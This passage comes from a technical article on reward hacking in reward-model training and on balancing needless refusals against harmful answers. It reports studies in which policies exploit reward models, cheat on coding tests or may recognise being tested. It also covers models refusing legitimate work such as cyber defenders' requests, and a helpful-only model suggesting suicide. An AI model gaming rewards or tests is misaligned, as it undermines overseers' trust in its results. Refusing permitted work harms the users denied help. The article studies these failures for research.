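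The researchers then retrained the counselling reward model on the faults they had found. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply and one that showed at least one of the faults, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited the new version too. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, but most of the faults were different from the earlier ones.

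This is good evidence that one round of corrections may not be enough, but it doesn't prove that the faults would continue forever. The researchers retrained the reward model only once, on one task. They also required each good reply in the new pairs to score highly under the old reward model, and this may have passed on some of that model's other biases.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It deducted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detected cheating on a coding task. As the penalty increased, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one coding test outside the training data and from 14% to 3% on another. A patch for one fault can therefore reduce related faults. However, cheating on code is easier to detect than evasion, because a program can often check whether the solution works.

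### Updating the rules during training

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers should change how training works instead of relying on ad hoc patches. Among other changes, it proposes updating the graders along with the policy so that the policy cannot keep exploiting the same blind spots.

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, does this with penalties. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses. It sees each one's reward and whether training is making that response more or less likely. It then looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

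$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The table shows the benchmark scores. "End" is the average over roughly the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
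|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The scores with penalties still declined slightly after their peak, but they ended above the best scores from the reward model alone. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured this method. But grading by a different model, Kimi K3, showed a similar advantage, with end scores of 4.05 with the penalties and 3.59 without them.

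A penalty can be too small to change the ranking. Reply C leads A by 0.8 points, so a single penalty of 0.5 would leave C 0.3 ahead. A second penalty for a different fault would put A first, but the system is designed to reject new penalties that duplicate an existing one. A developer who uses this method against refusals should therefore base $\lambda$ on the margins by which refusals outscore good answers.

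Dynalize can also miss rare faults. The 32 responses come from 16 prompts, and the system keeps a proposed penalty only if the fault appears for at least two of them. Suppose the policy refuses every question about household chemicals, and these make up 1% of the prompts. The chance that at least two of the 16 prompts are about household chemicals is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} - 16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{15} \approx 0.011.$$

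The roughly 40 checks in a 200-step run have only about a 35% chance of finding the fault. Adding a fixed set of harmless but sensitive questions to each check would make such refusals much easier to find. Even then, the method can only respond to faults after they appear in the policy's responses.

The developer also needs a held-out judge that is not given the list of rules. As the rubric experiments showed, a judge with the same list can rate a policy higher after it has become worse. The held-out judge should compare the current policy's replies with those from before training, and people should examine the cases where its verdict conflicts with the reward.

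This monitoring is worth testing before developers rely on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers add known biases to a grader and study how training exploits them. A developer could do the same on a small scale by giving extra reward to any reply that mentions reading the label. If the monitoring does not detect that such replies are becoming common, it will probably miss accidental biases of the same size.

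### Training broad traits

Another reply to the patching argument is to train general traits, such as honesty, instead of writing a rule for each fault. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and education. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They aimed for difficult cases that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would handle well.

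These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on only the standard mixture, with the same amount of compute. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

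Two further experiments suggest that the model learned more than answers to particular kinds of question. When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The second experiment showed that the reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven.

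Some of the gains could come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from ChatGPT or other production traffic, which is harder to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

In the study, refusals also rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where more of the requests are risky. The paper doesn't report how many of the extra refusals were needless. Several of the traits concern risk and uncertainty, so a model could plausibly learn to decline some requests it should answer.

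When the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so the additional refusals do not account for the gains. Training broad traits may therefore reduce the need for patches against deception and reward hacking, but a developer would still have to measure refusals on ordinary questions. The training conversations could include harmless questions with alarming wording, and criteria that penalise needless refusals.

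### Side effects of rewarding compliance

A developer who penalises refusals too broadly may train the model to answer harmful requests. Anti-refusal training rewards a model for answering requests it would otherwise refuse, and researchers sometimes use it to make helpful-only models. These models have legitimate uses, such as Mu and colleagues' grader for disallowed content.

The concern is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. A leading explanation is that the training changes the model's general character as well as its response to one type of request. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple anti-refusal training produced wider misalignment and an incoherent character, and training the model to follow a consistent character reduced both.

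OpenAI found a milder effect in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model's developers removed safety-related questions and refusals from the training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every query. The model scored 7% on a misalignment test. Its bad responses came from a few narrow areas, including one in which it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general misalignment.

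These findings do not necessarily conflict. The models, training data and tests may all affect the results, and a large, extensively trained model could be less affected than a small one. OpenAI's result does show that a model can be unsafe without being generally misaligned, because a low average can hide a few very serious failures.

A developer can correct needless refusals without rewarding answers to harmful requests. To do this, the developer limits the reward for answering to prompts that the policy should answer, and keeps harmful prompts in the training set with rewards for good refusals. This depends on sorting the prompts correctly. If a dangerous request is misclassified as harmless, the reward will encourage the policy to answer it.

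The developer should also test behaviour that the new rule was not meant to change, such as honesty, advice to vulnerable users and cheating on tasks, and score each area separately. If any score worsens as refusals fall, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy and use a weaker or narrower reward. Training the model towards a consistent character may also help, but it does not replace these tests.

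### Staying close to known data

Developers often try to stop a policy from exploiting the reward by keeping it close to behaviour that the training data cover well. Researchers call this training "conservative" or "pessimistic", meaning that it steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses, not that it makes the policy cautious towards users. A conservative policy may answer nearly everything if the model it started from did so.

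The KL penalty is the most common conservative method. It also tends to preserve the starting model's faults, so if that model often refuses harmless questions, a strong KL penalty will make those refusals harder to remove.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can increase reward hacking later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimisation, using three settings for how strongly it should stay close to the original model. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems against the average score of three small reward models. They measured real quality by the share of correct answers.

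The researchers measured the gap between reward $r$ and accuracy $a$ at each step $t$, relative to their starting values:

$$G(t) = \frac{r(t)}{|r(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{a(t)}{|a(0)| + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total damage is the sum of the positive gaps over the run. It was 31.1 for the least conservative setting, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

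These figures are weak evidence for the paradox. The experiment compared only three settings, and three random numbers have a one-in-six chance of falling in increasing order. The more conservative settings also used a stronger penalty in the second stage of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage.

The gap may be an unreliable measure. It was negative for most of training and fell to about −3 million in the least conservative run, possibly because the model in that run answered none of the first questions correctly. With $\varepsilon$ at about 0.00000012, a later rise in accuracy to 36% would produce a gap of that size. The run would then have been a clear success, but the size of the drop would reflect only the choice of $\varepsilon$.

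Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also fits their measurements poorly. They propose that conservative training makes responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models are unreliable. But entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and in their appendix they derive the opposite relationship between conservatism and entropy. The reward models did disagree more about the most conservative policy's responses, although those responses were closer to the reward models' training data. The paper is a reason to test conservative training, but not enough evidence to avoid it.

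A different approach is to make the reward model pessimistic and let the policy move freely. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{best}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

$y_{\text{best}}$ is the highest-scoring of 64 responses sampled from a starting model. $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary response from a reference model, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss on the preference labels, weighted by $\gamma$. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses that the reward model currently rates highest, while the last term keeps the scores consistent with the labels.

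The researchers tested this with 1-billion-parameter models that summarised online posts. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed badly, but training against the pessimistic one worked well. Its best result was only slightly better than that of the ordinary model with a KL penalty, and combining the pessimistic model with a KL penalty was worse than using either protection alone. The successful policy trained without the penalty had moved about 12 times as far from its reference model, measured by KL divergence, as the policy trained with the ordinary model and the penalty. Moving far from known data is therefore not always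 harmful, and the reward's accuracy on the responses the policy reaches matters more.

Neither study measured refusals, but the formula suggests when a pessimistic reward model could correct scores that favour them. If refusal C has a high score only because the data contain no comparison between it and a good answer, it will often be $y_{\text{best}}$, and its score will fall. If raters actually preferred refusals, the loss on the labels will counteract this correction. The correction will also be weak if the reference model usually refuses the same questions, because $y_{\text{best}}$ and $y_{\text{ref}}$ will then both be refusals with similar scores.

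Pessimistic reward models, which give lower scores to unfamiliar responses, could even make evasion worse. If the data contain many vague replies to questions about chemicals but few detailed ones, such a model might lower the score of a detailed reply more than that of a vague one. Before training a policy, a developer should therefore score the same good answers, vague replies and refusals with the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, and check that the good answers' scores have not fallen relative to the others.

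## Choosing and measuring how cautious to be

A better training method can sometimes reduce needless refusals without producing more harmful answers. When no available method can do this, refusing fewer harmless requests means answering more harmful ones, and the developer has to decide how many of each mistake to accept.

### Reducing both mistakes

Safe-completions made OpenAI's models more helpful without an overall loss of safety, and Rule Based Rewards removed most needless refusals with a small loss of safety. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, directly compared a better method with making a model less cautious. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless requests with alarming wording, all paired with answers. To make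 the model less cautious, they gave the harmful examples less weight.

Their own method, GOAL, changes how the model learns from the alarming but harmless examples. Each training example pushes the model's weights in a direction called its gradient. The harmful examples push in a few shared directions, partly because their refusals resemble one another. Ten directions accounted for 78% of the harmful examples' combined gradients (measured by squared size), compared with 29% for ordinary requests with helpful answers. The figure was 57% when the researchers paired ordinary requests with the same refusals, so repetitive wording explains only part of the pattern.

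GOAL takes the gradient $g$ of each alarming but harmless example and removes the part that lies in those ten directions:

$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto them. The harmful examples keep their full gradients, so the model still learns to refuse. A second training term keeps the model's internal representations of harmful and alarming but harmless requests apart.

The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse, averaged over five test sets, and the number of unsafe responses to 616 harmful prompts, calculated from the published safety scores.

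| Training | Harmless prompts not refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5% | 15 |
| Harmful examples at three-quarters weight | 86.9% | 42 |
| Harmful examples at half weight | 87.5% | 77 |
| GOAL | 90.9% | 11 |

Halving the weight of the harmful examples gained 2 percentage points and added 62 unsafe responses. GOAL did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. Three of the five test sets came from the same sources as the alarming but harmless training examples, though the prompts were different. On the other two, the half-weight model refused about as rarely as GOAL, so GOAL's clearest advantage is in safety. A developer who tried only different weights would have thought the trade-off much worse than it was.

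### Comparing the costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. Suppose also that model X refuses 15% of the harmless requests and answers none of the harmful ones, while model Y refuses 3% of the harmless requests and answers 3% of the harmful ones.

X makes 14,850 needless refusals and Y makes 2,970, a difference of 11,880. Y also gives 30 harmful answers. The two models are equally good if one harmful answer is as bad as $11{,}880 / 30 = 396$ needless refusals. If a harmful answer is worse than that, X is better.

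In general, let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ a model's rate of needless refusals and $m$ its rate of harmful answers. The break-even ratio is

$$k^* = \frac{(1-h)(f_X - f_Y)}{h\,(m_Y - m_X)}.$$

The table applies this to the same two models with different shares of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | Extra needless refusals by X | Harmful answers by Y | Break-even ratio |
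|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,988 | 3 | 3,996 |
| 1% | 11,880 | 30 | 396 |
| 10% | 10,800 | 300 | 36 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4 |

A homework helper that receives very few harmful requests would need a much stronger reason to use X than a service that attracts many attackers.

A single score hides this choice. If a test gives equal weight to harmless and harmful prompts, X scores 92.5% and Y scores 97%. When 1% of requests are harmful, 1% of each group is 990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, so equal weighting treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 needless refusals. A developer who picks the model with the higher average has accepted that ratio, perhaps without noticing. A third model that answered every harmless request and 15% of the harmful ones would score the same as X but give 150 harmful answers.

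The right ratio depends on the topic. A harmful answer about picking a simple lock may be only as bad as ten needless refusals, because the instructions are easy to find, and that favours Y. Instructions for spreading a dangerous pathogen could be as bad as a million needless refusals, and X would then be better even if only one request in 100,000 were harmful. Some needless refusals are also worse than others. Someone who has just mixed bleach with ammonia and started coughing, for example, needs an answer at once.

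Users' repeated attempts matter too. If each attempt to get a harmful answer from Y had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary users can also reword a refused request, which makes some needless refusals less harmful, but many will give up.

These comparisons need reliable error rates, but a model that answers none of $n$ harmful test prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit with 95% confidence). After 200 prompts, that limit is 1.5%. If X's true rate were 1.5%, it would give 15 harmful answers and the break-even ratio would double to 792.

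### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 harmless questions of each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others concern video games, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful questions made by changing a few words, such as how to kill a person instead of a Python process. A model that answers everything therefore fails on the harmful questions.

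In responses labelled by hand, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% (16 questions), and 13 of those were about fictional characters' private details.

XSTest is better at finding faults than at ruling them out, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. Its questions are single English sentences, each asked in a single-turn conversation. The researchers also counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so a policy that gave bad answers to all 250 harmless questions could get a perfect score on them.

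Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found that XSTest had become too easy, because Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the harmless questions properly, so they automated writing harder ones. A lightly restricted model, Mixtral, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still look risky. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, another model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the three models judged the answer safe.

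Cui and colleagues produced 80,000 harmless prompts. They selected about 1,000 hard ones that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

OR-Bench's hard set separates models that look similar on XSTest. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the original Llama 2 7B Chat answered 80% of the XSTest questions but only 26% of the hard prompts. The newer Qwen3-8B answered 96% and 84%. Part of such an improvement may arise because the hard prompts were chosen from those that models available in 2024 had refused, which makes those models look worse than a new model with the same overall tendency to refuse.

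OR-Bench's labels also depend on which models voted. The researchers rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because its verdicts were too conservative and agreed less with those of the other judges. In the results, Claude models had the most needless refusals. They may have been too cautious, but the choice of judges had already favoured a more permissive definition of "safe".

The hard set is particularly at risk of containing harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless, because it consists of prompts that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. If a harmful prompt were then ten times as likely as a harmless one to enter the hard set, about 15% of the set would be harmful unless someone removed those prompts. A developer should read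 the prompts that a model refuses before training it to answer them.

### Useful Compliance

Both benchmarks can give a policy credit for evasive answers. Chen and colleagues address this with a stricter measure, Useful Compliance. A response to a harmless prompt counts only if it does not refuse or evade the question and scores at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness.

Three people rated responses from three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat to the same 200 harmless prompts, without knowing which version had written each one. A response counted as non-refusing only if all three raters agreed. ACTOR is an earlier method that fine-tunes a single layer of the model. The last column is the share of non-refusing responses that were useful, calculated from the other two columns.

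| Training | Did not refuse | Useful Compliance | Useful, if not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.5% | 66.5% | 85% |
| ACTOR | 85.0% | 70.0% | 82% |
| GOAL | 90.0% | 76.0% | 84% |

Counting only refusals would have overstated GOAL's share of useful responses by 14 percentage points. Reassuringly, the last column barely changes: GOAL gave more answers, and they were about as likely to be useful as before.

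GPT-5.1 rated the same responses and ranked the three methods in the same order, with a Useful Compliance rate of 78.5% for GOAL. With only 200 prompts, chance could plausibly produce a 6-point gap, so the results don't establish that GOAL is better than ACTOR. The raters also scored completeness, but Useful Compliance doesn't include it, so a response that answers only one of two questions could still count.

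### Refusing cyber defenders

General test sets can miss needless refusals in a specialised field. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from legitimate defenders.

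A program that searched for typical phrases classed 12.2% of the responses as refusals, including soft refusals and vague help. Scale's own summary, Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes all of these as outright refusals, which is stronger than the paper's definition. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. It varied even more by task:

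| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The figures for individual tasks are probably too high. The program counted any response with a phrase such as "potentially malicious" as a refusal, though a good answer about malware might well contain that phrase. In a check of 200 responses, the program classed 50% as refusals and the researchers classed 35%. The reported 80% agreement implies that about 65 of the 100 responses the program flagged were real refusals, and that it missed about 5 among the other 100. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the overall figure would stay at about 12%, because the missed refusals would offset the false ones, but the figure for system hardening would fall to about 31%.

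The models refused 30.5% of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But judging by the percentages, only about 120 requests contained any of these terms, so nearly nine in ten refusals came from requests without them. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals much better than one that used only these terms and claims of authorisation. A developer who corrected only for these terms would therefore miss most of the refusals.

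Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 13.7% when the researchers rewrote the same requests without those details. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to get around safety training. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both a claim of authorisation and an attack-related term, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten of these.

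The models date from 2024, so current rates may be very different. The study also judges refusals needless using facts about the competition that the models could not verify. Some of the requests would have been risky to grant to a stranger, such as one for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. Better training can help a model recognise ordinary defensive work, but here a verified account would be better evidence than any claim in the prompt.

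### Caution in current models

Developers' recent reports show both better methods and deliberate caution. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of needless refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Cybersecurity is harder. In Anthropic's coding tests on that subject, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which is what a simple increase in caution would produce.

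OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests that try to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain in safety, but the figure doesn't measure how Astra responds to legitimate defenders. A developer also needs the refusal rate on matching harmless requests to tell whether the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more cautious.

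The filters around a model can matter more than the model's own refusals. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would switch fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Soon after the launch, an immunologist triggered them with standard cancer terminology. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes outside tests with much higher rates in some fields. Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure because ordinary sessions rarely concern the subjects that the filters cover.

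Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are useful. A user who gets a good answer from Opus 4.8 loses much less than one who gets no answer, so switching to another model instead of refusing makes false alarms less harmful and a stricter filter easier to justify.

Anthropic later improved its biology filter by consulting experts inside and outside the company, describing harmless uses in more detail in the filter's written rules, and retraining it on new data. The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests and still generally catches harmful ones. Some of the improvement may come from the new definition of what the filter should allow, so a fair comparison would test both filters on the same prompts with the same labels.

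### The case for helpfulness and the case for strict refusals

Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe and usually has a downside. It asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response to the whole group. If the possible harm is small, Claude can help even when most of those people have bad intentions. If the possible harm is extreme, Claude should decline even when only one person in a million could cause it. This is close to the calculation for models X and Y, where the answer also depends on the share of harmful requests and the severity of the harm.

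OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes a related position. Since October 2026, it has been based on faithfulness to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, with minimising harm as a separate value. Cui and colleagues cite OpenAI's example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. A model should answer, even though a thief could send the same message, because the answer helps the shopkeeper and tells a thief little that is new.

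Strict refusals are easiest to justify when one mistake could be catastrophic. Understanding AI explains that Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public in April 2026. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses. Those filters still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. If the alternative to a strict filter is no public release, even a filter with many false alarms can leave most users better off.

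Röttger and colleagues, who designed XSTest to find needless refusals, also defend some of them. They argue that refusing harmless requests limits a model's usefulness but does not obviously cause harm. A developer might therefore have a model refuse some questions about fictional violence, so that attackers cannot get real instructions by claiming to write a novel.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals can cause harm. A refusal can slow a defender during an attack, while the attacker may be using a model without safety training. An autonomous defensive agent may be unable to reword a refused request, which could leave the system exposed. This argument is strong when attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, but weaker for the most capable models, because refusing withholds help that attackers cannot easily replace.

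A developer can set different levels of caution for different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. Suppose flagged accounts send 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, and 600 of those are harmful. Using model X for these accounts and model Y for everyone else adds 48 needless refusals and prevents 18 harmful answers, compared with using Y for everyone. That is fewer than three needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, compared with 396 when everyone gets X. The benefit depends on accurate flags, and attackers may open new accounts. Legitimate security researchers are also more likely than most users to look suspicious, so the developer should measure their refusal rate separately and give them a way to verify that their work is legitimate.
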